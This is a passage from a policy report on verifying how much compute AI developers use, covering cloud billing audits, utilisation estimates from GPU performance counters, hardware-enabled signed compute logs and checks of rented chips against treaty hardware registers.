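Declared runs are also hard to compare with a hardware inventory, because research, evaluations and everyday use of finished models all occupy chips without adding to any run's total. If the tenant with 16,000 H100s declared one run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, that run would account for only 19% of the operations its chips performed that year.

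A regulator can still use the two kinds of record together to check a declaration. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁴ operations for a run, and its provider's records show 26.7 million H100-hours over the same weeks. If all those hours went into the run, utilisation was below 10%, which is very low for a company that can afford so many chips. There may be an innocent explanation, such as other work on the same chips, but the regulator would have good reason to ask for the training logs.

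## Provider audits: estimating operations from cloud bills

If a provider could estimate operations from its records of chips and hours, a regulator could compare that estimate with the developer's own figure.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that American providers verify the identity of any customer whose computing passes a threshold, as banks must do with their clients. It sets the threshold in total operations, partly because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. A provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

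Converting a bill into operations is hard because the bill doesn't include utilisation. Suppose a provider assumes 20% utilisation and the customer actually reaches 50%. The first warning, set at half the threshold, would then come when the customer was already at 125% of it.

### Theoretical and empirical budgets

In 2024, Heim and colleagues developed the idea of estimating how much compute a customer used on a cluster, whatever the customer used it for, and called it "compute accounting". They describe a theoretical and an empirical compute budget. The theoretical budget multiplies the number of chips by peak speed, time and utilisation, as the European Commission's hardware-based method does.

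The provider takes the number of chips and the rental time from its billing records and the peak speed from a data sheet, so it has to guess only the utilisation. If it assumes 100% utilisation and uses the speed for the chip's fastest number format, the result is an upper limit on the operations performed. This would clear most customers without further work, since few rent enough chips to train an advanced model.

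The empirical budget replaces the guess with measurements. The table shows the kinds of evidence Heim and colleagues list and how easily they think a customer could distort each one.

| Evidence | What it contributes | Availability | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips requested and hours used | The theoretical budget | Providers collect it for billing | Hardly or not at all |
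| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Some providers collect it | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Network traffic between servers | Which servers are working on the same job | Some providers collect it | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
| Use of the chip's cores and memory | A closer estimate of operations | Difficult to get on bare-metal servers | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
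| Operation counts by number format | A direct measurement | Unusual for individual customers | Yes, possibly at a moderate cost |

On a bare-metal server, the customer controls all the software. These servers are common in large AI clusters, so a provider may have the least detailed measurements for its most important tenants. It can still measure a server's power use from outside, but power doesn't rise in proportion to operations, and the provider would need to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip.

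Even a perfect count of a customer's operations includes experiments and other work besides training. Egan and Heim suggest that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training it. A customer whose chips performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations may therefore have used between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ of them to train the model.

### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald turned compute accounting into a procedure for export controls. They had in mind foreign cloud companies that buy American chips on condition that they limit how much compute they supply to certain customers. Their "compute provisioning audit" has four steps:

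1. The provider collects its bills and allocation logs, which record the chips it assigned to each customer and when. It adds measurements of utilisation or power if it has them.
2. It calculates the operations for each customer. If it has no measured utilisation, it uses a default or makes an estimate from power.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks them against the chip-hours it billed.
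4. Twice a year, it reports every customer's total, with supporting records, to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor.

The check in the third step is useful when the job records and the bills come from separate systems. If a customer's jobs account for 600,000 chip-hours and its bill shows 720,000, the chips may have been idle for the other 120,000, or the log may be missing a job. But if the provider calculated the operations from billed hours and a default utilisation, the check only compares the bill with itself.

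The provider carries out all four steps, so the regulator receives a self-declaration with evidence attached. Someone else then has to test the evidence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest the Bureau or independent auditors that it accredits, but the Bureau is short of money and staff and has no accreditation system. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the research organisation where Grunewald works, argues for creating such a system. IAPS estimates that audits would add negligible costs to exports as valuable as AI chips. That estimate may not apply to rentals, since checking a shipment is much simpler than checking six months of allocation logs.

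Auditors would also have to read bills from many companies, and a common format called FOCUS could help. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), the four leading cloud providers adopted FOCUS for exporting billing data in 2024, and the version released in June 2026 added ways to reconcile charges with invoices and to mark a billing period as final. FOCUS has no columns specific to AI, so providers would probably have to supply utilisation and number formats separately. The next version is due to identify the person, workload or AI agent behind each charge.

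With reporting only twice a year, a tenant could start and finish a 90-day training run between two reports, and the regulator would learn of it months later. Egan and Heim's running total would at least let the provider step in during the run.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as novel, of medium effectiveness and relatively invasive. "Novel" means that nobody uses it yet, for export controls or anything else. "Medium" means that it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. The ratings are their own judgement, and they have not tested the method. They rate on-site inspections of chips as highly effective but invasive.

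They wrote before the US remote-access rule of November 2026, when export regulations didn't yet cover cloud access directly. The rule limits aggregate TPP, so a report that lists only operations can't show whether a data centre complied. An auditor checking compliance would need the allocation logs from the first step but could skip the calculation in the second.

### Sensitivity to the default utilisation

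A tenant billed for 10 million H100-hours would pay about $20 million at $2 an hour. At 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10²⁵ 16-bit operations. With a default utilisation of 20%, the declared total is 7.1 × 10²⁴. With a default of 50%, it is 1.8 × 10²⁵, two and a half times as much for the same bill. Any default above 28% puts the total over 10²⁵ operations.

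Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below or far above a threshold, because the compute that goes into AI systems varies by orders of magnitude. If so, a 2.5-fold error would seldom matter. This argument is reasonable for a threshold that only triggers an identity check. It is weaker for a cap, because a cap gives tenants a reason to stop just below it, where errors matter most.

The regulator must also decide when a provider may use the default. Suppose the default is 40% and providers can choose between it and a measurement. A provider whose tenant reaches 50% will use the default, and one whose tenant reaches 20% will report the measurement, so the declared totals will be too low overall. A default of 60%, which is higher than most tenants achieve, would give providers a reason to measure.

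Measured utilization can also mislead, because common monitoring tools report the share of time a chip was doing any work. A chip can show nearly 100% while performing 40% of the operations it could. A provider that puts the first percentage into the formula will get a total more than twice the true one.

### The assumed peak speed

Heim and colleagues give an example of the theoretical budget in a footnote. To perform the 10²⁶ operations in the former American reporting threshold, they write, a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the H100's usual 16-bit peak, the formula gives a different answer:

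60,000 × 989 trillion × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds = 1.6 × 10²⁶

That is more than 1.5 times the threshold. At this speed, 60,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 57 days, and about 38,000 chips would reach it in 90. The footnote doesn't state a peak speed, so a reader can't tell where the difference comes from. The figures would fit a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second, but no version of the H100 has that peak at 16 bits. They may include an allowance for interruptions or generous rounding.

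The table repeats the calculation with other peak speeds from NVIDIA's specifications.

| Peak speed assumed | Trillion operations per second | Operations by 60,000 chips in 90 days at 34% |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, ordinary 32-bit | 67 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| H100 NVL, dense 16-bit | 836 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| H100 SXM, dense 16-bit | 989 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| H100 SXM, dense 8-bit | 1,979 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The gap could hide tens of millions of chip-hours in a declaration, though it does no harm in a footnote meant to give a sense of scale. A provider that declares 10²⁶ operations should therefore also state the chip version, number format, peak speed and utilisation, and whether it measured or assumed the utilisation, so that the verifier can redo the calculation with its own figures.

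The 32-bit row is relevant because official statistics in China are based on 32-bit peaks, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), although developers do little of their training in that format. Other organisations use 16-bit speeds. The unit for planned futures contracts on the CME, an American exchange, is one H100 running at 16 bits for an hour. DataCanvas, a Chinese company, bills in "degrees". One degree is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the A100's peak, for an hour, so an H100-hour is about 3.2 degrees. If China and the United States exchanged declarations without agreeing on a format, their totals for identical H100 rentals could differ almost fifteenfold.

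Companies can also calibrate a chip's speed from experience instead of taking it from a data sheet. Li and colleagues, who work for a computing company in Shanghai, rate chips on several characteristics, including memory and communication. Their calibrated ratings differed from the ones they derived from data sheets by 74% for AMD's MI300X and 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B. A declaration that uses calibrated speeds needs to include the calibration, or nobody outside the company can reproduce it.

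### Splitting a run across providers

American banks have to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers split their transactions to stay below that threshold, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim point out that a developer could do the same with a training run by dividing it among several providers or accounts.

For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Every nine days it moves the run to another provider, and after 36 days it has used four. Each provider supplies only 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold. But each one sees a customer computing fast enough to reach the threshold in 29 days, which would be a good reason to ask questions.

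The rate is much less helpful if the developer uses all four providers at the same time. It could rent 25,000 H100s from each for 36 days and perform the same number of operations. Each provider would see a customer who, at that rate, would need almost four months to reach the threshold. Coordinating four clusters is harder than moving from one to the next, but training methods that tolerate slow connections make it possible.

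Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting is impractical for the most advanced models. A new generation typically needs about ten times as much compute as the one before. If the threshold is just above what current models use, the developer of a next-generation model would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it, and few companies can supply even one such share. The argument is convincing for a run of ten times the threshold, but a run that exceeds the threshold by 50% needs only two providers.

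The remaining option is for providers to share information. Avellar and Grunewald think that, to be effective, their audits would probably need a platform for this, similar to those that banks use to detect fraud. The medium rating therefore seems too high for an audit without one. A tenant could even stay below Avellar and Grunewald's GPU-hour threshold for audits by splitting its rentals finely enough.

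Competitors that exchange information about their customers may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats, and they recommend official guidance for compute providers. They also suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries that appear on both of their lists without revealing the others. Two providers could use it to identify a shared customer, and then add up that customer's operations.

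This works only if the customer uses the same identity with both providers. A developer that rents through a different shell company each time would produce no matches, so the providers also need to know who owns their customers. Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Morrison Foerster explain that the rule applies to a customer if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a covered country. With this information, providers could match customers by owner instead of by name.

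A regulator that receives reports from every provider in its jurisdiction could do the matching itself, which would avoid most of the antitrust problem, but it would still miss providers elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore see international coordination as essential, and suggest a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

### Collusion and in-house computing

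Heim and colleagues consider billing records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. This protects well against a dishonest customer, but not against a dishonest provider, which writes the records itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that accounting based on declared chips and tasks might fail to detect deliberate misrepresentation. Avellar and Grunewald accept that companies could falsify the documents their methods rely on, but reply that every check makes cheating harder, and that the difficulty adds up when a regulator combines several methods.

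Bills are harder to fake than logs because the money appears in other records too. Suppose a provider rents out 10 million H100-hours at $2 each but declares only 4 million. An auditor who sees the $20 million payment will calculate a price of $5 an hour and ask why the customer paid so much. The provider and the customer could disguise some of the payment as a charge for storage or software, but both sets of accounts would have to match.

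Another check is to compare a provider's bills with what its hardware could deliver. Li and colleagues apply this to their own ten servers, which they rate at 59.5 units of capacity. In a 720-hour month, the servers could deliver at most 42,840 unit-hours, and the company billed 33,000. A bill for 50,000 would have indicated a problem. This check can detect providers that charge for computing they can't supply, but not those that help a customer evade a cap, because they would bill or declare too little.

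A company that uses its own chips creates no payment evidence. Google, for example, doesn't need to invoice its AI researchers for computing time. It needs software to assign the chips, so allocation logs should exist, but no outside customer has a second copy. Egan and Heim think companies with large in-house clusters should keep the same records as cloud providers, though they expect the US government would need new legal authority to require this.

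Close partnerships create a similar problem. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in partnerships such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, because both companies gain from rapid progress in AI. A partner that is also an investor may supply compute on special terms, which would make the price per chip-hour a less useful clue.

Their suggested remedies are a whistleblower scheme, licences that a provider can lose, direct inspections and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. The whistleblower scheme is probably the quickest to introduce, and Egan and Heim suggest a financial reward for employees who report suspected violations. Hiding a cluster of tens of thousands of chips requires the silence of many engineers and accountants, any of whom could report it. But whether anyone does is a matter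 of luck, and the scheme is less promising in a country whose government wants the cluster hidden.

Penalties also have to be large enough for companies to take the rules seriously. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Banks then filed far more reports, and customers became more evasive.

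### Customer confidentiality

A provider can account for its customers' compute without breaking a promise not to look at their work, as long as it relies on bills. Egan and Heim stress that the provider needs only the chip type and the number of chip-hours, both of which it already has, not the customer's code or data.

The totals can still be sensitive, because a competitor who knew how many operations a developer had bought in the last six months could estimate the size of a model before its release. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep the figures to themselves and contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Avellar and Grunewald's procedure protects customers less, because the regulator or auditor routinely receives a total for each audited customer. Avellar and Grunewald define a method as fully "invasive" if it requires sensitive,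 proprietary information about a company's operations, and half-yearly figures for an AI developer's computing are arguably that kind of information.

Rentals across borders add another difficulty, because the provider's government could obtain a foreign customer's figures. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues propose that American providers report to the customer's own government, which could then share some of the information with the United States. Rival countries are unlikely to accept this arrangement, so an agreement between them would need a different recipient that both sides trust.

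More accurate estimates require closer observation of the customer. A provider that measures how a customer's chips use their cores and memory learns something about the customer's software, even if it never reads the customer's files. Heim and colleagues propose that providers explain in their terms of service what they measure, how long they keep the data and what they use it for. They also suggest confidential computing, in which hardware protects the customer's code and data from the provider but can still confirm selected facts about the work. In 2024 they wrote that using it to audit how much compute a training run consumed was relatively unexplored.

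## Counting operations on the chip

A provider that works from bills has to assume a utilisation rate, but the chips could measure it. AI chips contain hardware performance counters, small circuits that count events such as the clock cycles in which a particular part of the chip is busy. Engineers normally use them to find out why a program is slow.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters to estimate utilisation without touching the tenant's software. A review of large internal clusters at NVIDIA, where the team works, had found that training jobs averaged about 20% utilisation over two weeks. Four-fifths of the workloads had no reported figure. A provider that assumed 40% utilisation by default would have declared about twice as many operations as the measured jobs performed.

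### From clock cycles to operations

The estimate combines one counter, which gives the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units are active, with the chip's clock speed:

utilisation ≈ share of cycles with matrix units active × actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

An H100 has 132 processing blocks, and the matrix units in each can perform 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. At the units' top speed of 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip reaches its usual peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Suppose the units are active in 45% of cycles, and the chip has slowed to 1.5 billion cycles per second to limit its heat. Utilisation is then 0.45 × 1.5 ÷ 1.83, or about 37% of peak, and a tenant running 1,000 such chips for 30 days performs about 0.95 × 10²⁴ operations.

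The counter ignores the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. This hardly matters for language models, because matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a typical layer. A tenant could avoid the count by moving the work to the ordinary units, but on an H100 they are only about a sixteenth as fast as the matrix units.

Clock speed is measured at a single moment, while the activity figure is an average over the whole interval. In one test on an H100, the clock jumped between 1.20 and 1.56 billion cycles per second, but readings taken every 30 seconds for 50 minutes still put utilisation within about 0.2 percentage points of the figure from readings every second. Using the wrong maximum clock speed causes a larger error. Other parts of the H100 can run at 1.98 billion cycles per second, and an operator who divided by that number would understate utilisation by almost 8%.

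### Accuracy in tests and in production

Pedersen and colleagues first tested the estimate on 3,500 matrix multiplications, for which they could calculate the exact number of operations. They ran 500 for each of seven combinations of chip and number format, using H100s and the B200-generation GB200. The average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points across the combinations, and the estimate was usually too high.

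Most of the error came from padding. The chip cuts each matrix into tiles of a fixed size and fills the incomplete ones with zeros, which it multiplies like any other numbers. For large matrices, padding adds a few percent to the work on average, but for very small ones it can add more than half. After correcting for padding, the team got at least 95% of the estimates within two points in every combination. A provider couldn't make this correction, because it would need to know the size of the tenant's matrices.

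The second test covered 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The training software reported a utilisation figure for each job, based on the model's design. The two methods gave nearly identical averages, 25.1% from the software and 25.0% from the counters, but their figures for individual jobs often differed. The table shows six of the thirteen job sizes.

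| Chips in the job | Jobs | Average utilisation reported by the software | Average difference from the counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 points |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 points |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 points |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 points |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 points |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 points |

For jobs on 768 chips or more, the average difference was at most about an eighth of the reported figure. That is well within the 30% error that the European Commission allows developers, and large jobs are the ones a regulator cares about.

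Some of the largest disagreements came from mistakes in the training software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation, while the counters showed 26%. The software had assumed that parts of the model were four times their actual width, which roughly tripled its count of operations. The corrected figure was 18%, still well below the counters' figure, perhaps because of padding or repeated calculations. In another group of jobs, the software treated every layer of a mixed design as the same type and reported 25%, compared with 16% from the counters.

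These errors were unintentional, made by people who had no threshold to stay under. A developer who declares a training run under the EU's architecture-based method uses the same kind of formula, so counter readings would be a useful check on the declared total.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The counter records that the matrix units are active, but not which number format they are processing. For the tenant with 1,000 H100s, a reading of 40% could mean 10²⁴ 16-bit operations or 2 × 10²⁴ 8-bit ones. On a GB200, which also handles 4-bit numbers, the highest possible count is four times the lowest.

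Pedersen and colleagues encountered this problem in a training run on 6,144 GB200s that mixed 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic. They calculated an average peak speed, weighted by the operations in each format:

average peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak speed in that format)

If half the operations on an H100 are 16-bit and half are 8-bit, the average peak is about 1,319 trillion operations per second. With the peak adjusted this way, the two methods agreed to within one percentage point on average over 711 hours of training. But the share of operations in each format came from the tenant's side, and a provider that can't see the tenant's software doesn't have it. The provider could instead multiply utilisation by TPP, which corrects for the format on an H100 or B200 but not fully on newer chips.

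Repeated calculations can also make the software and the counters disagree. During one run on 256 GB200s, the software reported 26% utilisation and the counters reported 34%. The chips were repeating calculations to save memory, and including these repeats in the software's formula raised its figure to 33%. The EU threshold excludes such repeats, so the counters would overstate the total by almost a third. They would be about right for a limit on all the operations the hardware performs.

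Access to the counters is a bigger obstacle than accuracy. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, a manual for its monitoring software, reading them requires administrator rights. On a bare-metal server, the tenant holds those rights. The software also returns blanks whenever somebody pauses collection, which NVIDIA recommends while a developer is using certain other measurement tools. A gap may therefore have a legitimate cause, and a rule for declarations would need to specify how to count the missing hours. Counting them at 100% utilisation would give tenants a reason to keep gaps short.

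Operations are harder to count when tenants want secrecy. NVIDIA switches off all performance counters when an H100 runs in its confidential computing mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the tenant is doing. A provider would therefore lose utilisation data for the tenants who take the most care to protect their work. The mode is also coming to slow work down less. In NVIDIA's tests on the B300, it barely slowed a language model answering requests.

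### A signed log that travels with the data

Utilisation readings stay with the provider, and nothing connects them to a particular model. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposed way to connect them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a small "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, inside a casing that shows signs of tampering. In the most secure version, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a component called the interlock, which the guarantee processor monitors.

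*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which gives an overview of the idea, compares the log to a receipt. Each intermediate result carries a record of the computing that went into it, all the way back to the random numbers with which training began. The log works as follows:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to erase any stored data. The interlock gives the chip a new session number and sets its count to zero.
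2. While the chip works, the interlock keeps the count up to date. It can use performance counters, the chip's instructions or an estimate from power.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its entire log, which lists every chip that has contributed and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are missing from its own log. For a chip that is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
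5. When a result leaves the cluster, it can take with it a signed certificate containing the full log.

Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. Separate entries would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000.

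A chip may still be computing while it sends data, so the attached log could be out of date before the transfer ends. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for operations the chip might perform during the transfer. If the chip exceeds the allowance, the transfer stops.

### Results from earlier work

A developer could try to hide computation by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as if it were ordinary data. If the model has a certificate, the operations already used to train it carry over to the new count. Two files from the same earlier run can be combined without counting any operations twice, because their logs share session numbers.

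For data without a certificate, the interlock records the amount and a hash, a short code calculated from the data and used to identify it. An auditor can later inspect samples of the data, confirm that people produced it, and sign a statement containing the same hash. Small amounts can enter without explanation, but the log keeps a running total.

The alternative is to delay outside data. If the hardware stops at 10²⁶ operations and accepts only data that is at least three months old, a developer who wants to reach 10²⁷ in stages would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from secretly working on the same run. But delays would be a nuisance for a tenant that answers users' questions, since every question is new outside data, so the allowance for small amounts of data would have to cover this traffic.

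Storage is a minor problem. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, and an entry for unexplained data needs 32 for the hash. A log for a million chips takes up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange. In a very large cluster, some machines could summarise the counts for a group of chips.

The log gives the operations that could have influenced one result, while a rental declaration would give the tenant's total. The log therefore leaves out a chip that spent a week on failed experiments and sent nothing to the others. It may also include unrelated work that a chip did before joining the run, unless the operator restarted the chip in between. To get the tenant's total, a verifier would add up the chips' own counts and could ignore how data moved between them.

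### What exists and what is missing

Only some of the parts are available today.

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Activity counters and software to read them | Available from several chipmakers |
| Signed proof that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Available for NVIDIA's Blackwell (B200 and B300) and Rubin generations |
| Signed counts of operations | Probably possible with new firmware |
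| A log attached to data moving between chips | Needs new or reprogrammed components on the data path |
| A tamper-evident casing | Exists for small security devices, but not for AI chips that give off up to 1,200 watts of heat |

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already collects most of the readings a provider would need. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists matrix-unit activity, clock speed and energy use. It also lists separate readings for integer, half-precision and double-precision matrix work, which would narrow down the number format. It lists none specifically for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point work.

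The service is free, and NVIDIA has published the source code of the program that collects the data. The program can't change any settings on the server. Once a day, the service checks signed evidence from each supported chip that the hardware is genuine and nobody has altered its configuration. The signatures don't cover the chip's utilisation readings, so they would not reveal that somebody had edited the readings afterwards. The service is voluntary, and NVIDIA says customers install it themselves.

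Firmware, the low-level software built into a device, would sign the counts. NVIDIA's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors that might be able to do this. These processors accept only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so nobody could add the feature without the company's help.

For the travelling log, *Technical Options* favours changing the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster and which operators can replace. Chips in the same rack exchange data over direct links that bypass the network card, so the designers would probably have to treat those chips as one contributor or read their memory as well.

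The proposal estimates that an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could develop a working system, and that deployment could follow within two to four years if the system fits easily into existing hardware. Building it into the AI chips would be more secure but slower. The new chips would displace the old ones in advanced AI development an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chipmaker starts work. These estimates date from April 2025, when the existing prototype measured only power.

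### Whether operations are comparable

Multiplying two matrices takes the same number of multiplications and additions on any conventional chip, so counts of completed operations should be easier to compare than peak speeds. However, chipmakers' tools count different things.

Amazon's tools for its Trainium chips can report different operation counts for the same job. AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide* describes a direct reading of floating-point operations per second for each core, which NVIDIA's activity counter doesn't provide. But AWS's *Neuron Explorer Glossary* distinguishes a raw count from an adjusted one, in which an 8-bit operation counts as half because the chip performs it twice as fast. A job with 10²⁴ 8-bit operations would have a raw count of 10²⁴ and an adjusted count of 5 × 10²³.

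AWS also counts useful operations separately from all the operations the hardware performs. The useful count excludes padding and the rearranging of matrices, even though the matrix units do some of that rearranging. For Ascend chips, Huawei's *AI Core Metrics View* gives the share of cycles spent on each of several number formats, and separate operation rates for matrix and other arithmetic. Those readings could show which formats were used, which NVIDIA's main counter does not. A treaty would need to define one count and have each manufacturer show how its readings convert to it.

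Even the tenant may not know which format the hardware used. NVIDIA's math library determines how each matrix multiplication runs, and it sometimes sends work in TF32, a format for 32-bit data, to circuits meant for 16-bit numbers.

Newer chip designs make the comparison harder. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip works with tensor contractions, which do more computing with each piece of data and can combine arrays with more dimensions than a matrix. Groq's chips keep all their data in on-chip memory and can read it at 150 terabytes per second, about 45 times as fast as an H100 reads its main memory. Critics of compute metrics conclude that a FLOP on one design is no longer the same unit as a FLOP on another.

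This objection is strong against peak speed, because a chip that seldom waits for data gets more done than its data sheet suggests. It is weaker against completed operations, since a tensor contraction still consists of countable multiplications and additions. It applies fully to chips with one model wired into their circuits, like those the company Taalas builds. Such a chip may have no separate instructions to count, and a verifier would do better to measure how much text it produces.

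Some kinds of waste add chip-hours but few operations. On one of NVIDIA's internal clusters, a debugging option left on during a job with 256 H100s kept the chips waiting most of the time. Removing it raised utilisation two and a half times, so with the option on, the job would have needed about two and a half times as many chip-hours for the same training, but roughly the same number of operations. Padding, repeated calculations and retraining after a crash do add operations. A regulator who wants to know how much computation a model's training required would exclude these extra operations, but an inspector comparing operations with the hardware should include them, because they kept the chips busy.

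### Trusting the measuring device

Each step from the bill towards the chip gives a figure closer to the tenant's actual use, but requires deeper access and more people for the verifier to trust.

| Evidence | Access needed | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours | Billing and assignment records | The provider |
| Activity counters | Administrator rights on the server | The provider and the chipmaker, and on bare-metal servers the tenant |
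| Signed log | A processor on the data path, inside a sealed casing | Whoever designs, makes and updates the processor and the casing |

A signature proves that nobody has changed a number since the device recorded it, but not that the number was correct. The FlexHEG log accepts each chip's own count without checking it. If that count comes from an activity counter and an assumed number format, the signed total includes the errors that Pedersen and colleagues measured, and possibly a twofold or fourfold error if the assumed format is wrong.

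Rival governments will find this trust hardest to give. China has little reason to believe a count from firmware that only NVIDIA can inspect, and the United States would feel the same about Huawei's. *Technical Options* proposes publishing the guarantee processor's design so that any party can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another suggestion is to install three processors from different manufacturers and accept a result if at least two of them produce it. The guarantee processor could also recalculate a random sample of the chip's results, making it harder for the chip to misreport its work.

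Updates need similar protection, because new firmware could change how the device counts. The proposal would require signatures from several parties, for example five of seven governments, before a device accepts an update. No single government could then alter the count, but a security flaw would stay open until enough of them signed the fix.

The casing remains the least certain part. A well-funded state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, according to the proposal, and nobody outside such state programmes knows what that would cost per device. But for checking declarations, the casing only has to make tampering visible. To hide a large training run, a state would have to open thousands of casings without leaving a mark that inspectors could find on any they sampled.

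## Matching rentals to hardware inventories under an international agreement

Even a perfect count from all of a state's declared chips would leave out any undeclared ones. Proposals for verifying international AI agreements therefore call for both a list of hardware and an account of its use. Rented compute belongs in the account of use, but the total must still match the hardware list.

### What the proposals would have states declare

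The most detailed hardware list comes from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under its proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

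Under the draft, any connected or co-located group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. Each state has 120 days to submit a register of these clusters, with the location, type and quantity of the chips and their serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before transferring chips.

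The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents and defines one as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824. By that measure, seven B200s are just under the limit of 16 and eight are over it. The draft is less specific about use. Inspectors would continuously verify "total chip usage" at each declared cluster, and operators might have to declare their workloads and operations. A technical body would choose the methods later.

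*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies declare both the large clusters they own, meaning those with thousands of high-end chips, and how they use them. The verifier would then check, among other things, that nobody used a declared cluster for a large undeclared workload. The paper calls this "compute accounting", a term Heim and colleagues had used for estimating one customer's compute. Here it means comparing the declared uses with everything the chips did, in either chip-hours or operations.

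Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a data centre operator only has to show that the unexplained hours of chip use are too few for a prohibited training run, not account for every hour. The operator can also rule out some chips. If network limits prevent a group of, say, 128 chips from exchanging much data with the rest, those chips can't contribute efficiently to a large run, whoever is renting them.

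### How far the proposals cover rentals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the policies in eight proposals, including these three. Seven have a registry of chip locations and five require reports on compute use. Only two require compute providers to verify their customers' identities, and only one of those, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, also requires usage reports. Under most of the proposals, a verifier would therefore know where the chips are but couldn't reliably identify who is renting them.

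Under the MIRI draft, a rental doesn't change the register, because the chips stay where they are, and the notice period for transfers doesn't apply. But renting could become more common under the treaty, since owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Countries outside the agreement could also rent chips inside it, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

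Baker and colleagues come closest to covering rentals, because their declarations apply to cloud providers as well as to the companies that use the compute. But a tenant with 700 H100s would fall below their threshold of thousands of chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe a basic registry of chip use that would record whether each workload was training or inference, which model and project it belonged to, and how large it was. The tenant's name would be easy to add. They see customer identity checks as a step towards such a registry but doubt that the checks would work between states, presumably because a government that wanted to cheat could tell its own providers what to record.

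### Capacity at one moment

The balance between declared use and installed hardware, given for each unit here and in the next two subsections, is an original derivation from the unit's definition. For reserved capacity, the following should hold for each chip model at a site:

rented + own use + idle = installed

Chips under repair count as idle. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s. One tenant rents 700, the provider uses 200 and the other 100 are idle, including 20 that are broken. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can check this in a single visit. Broken chips have to stay on the list, because otherwise a provider could write off working chips and secretly rent them out. The MIRI draft treats a broken chip as a working one until the coalition certifies its destruction.

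All the figures in this sum must refer to the same moment. A tenant's peak capacity may be the right figure for the US limit on remote access, but it can't be used here because tenants reach their peaks at different times.

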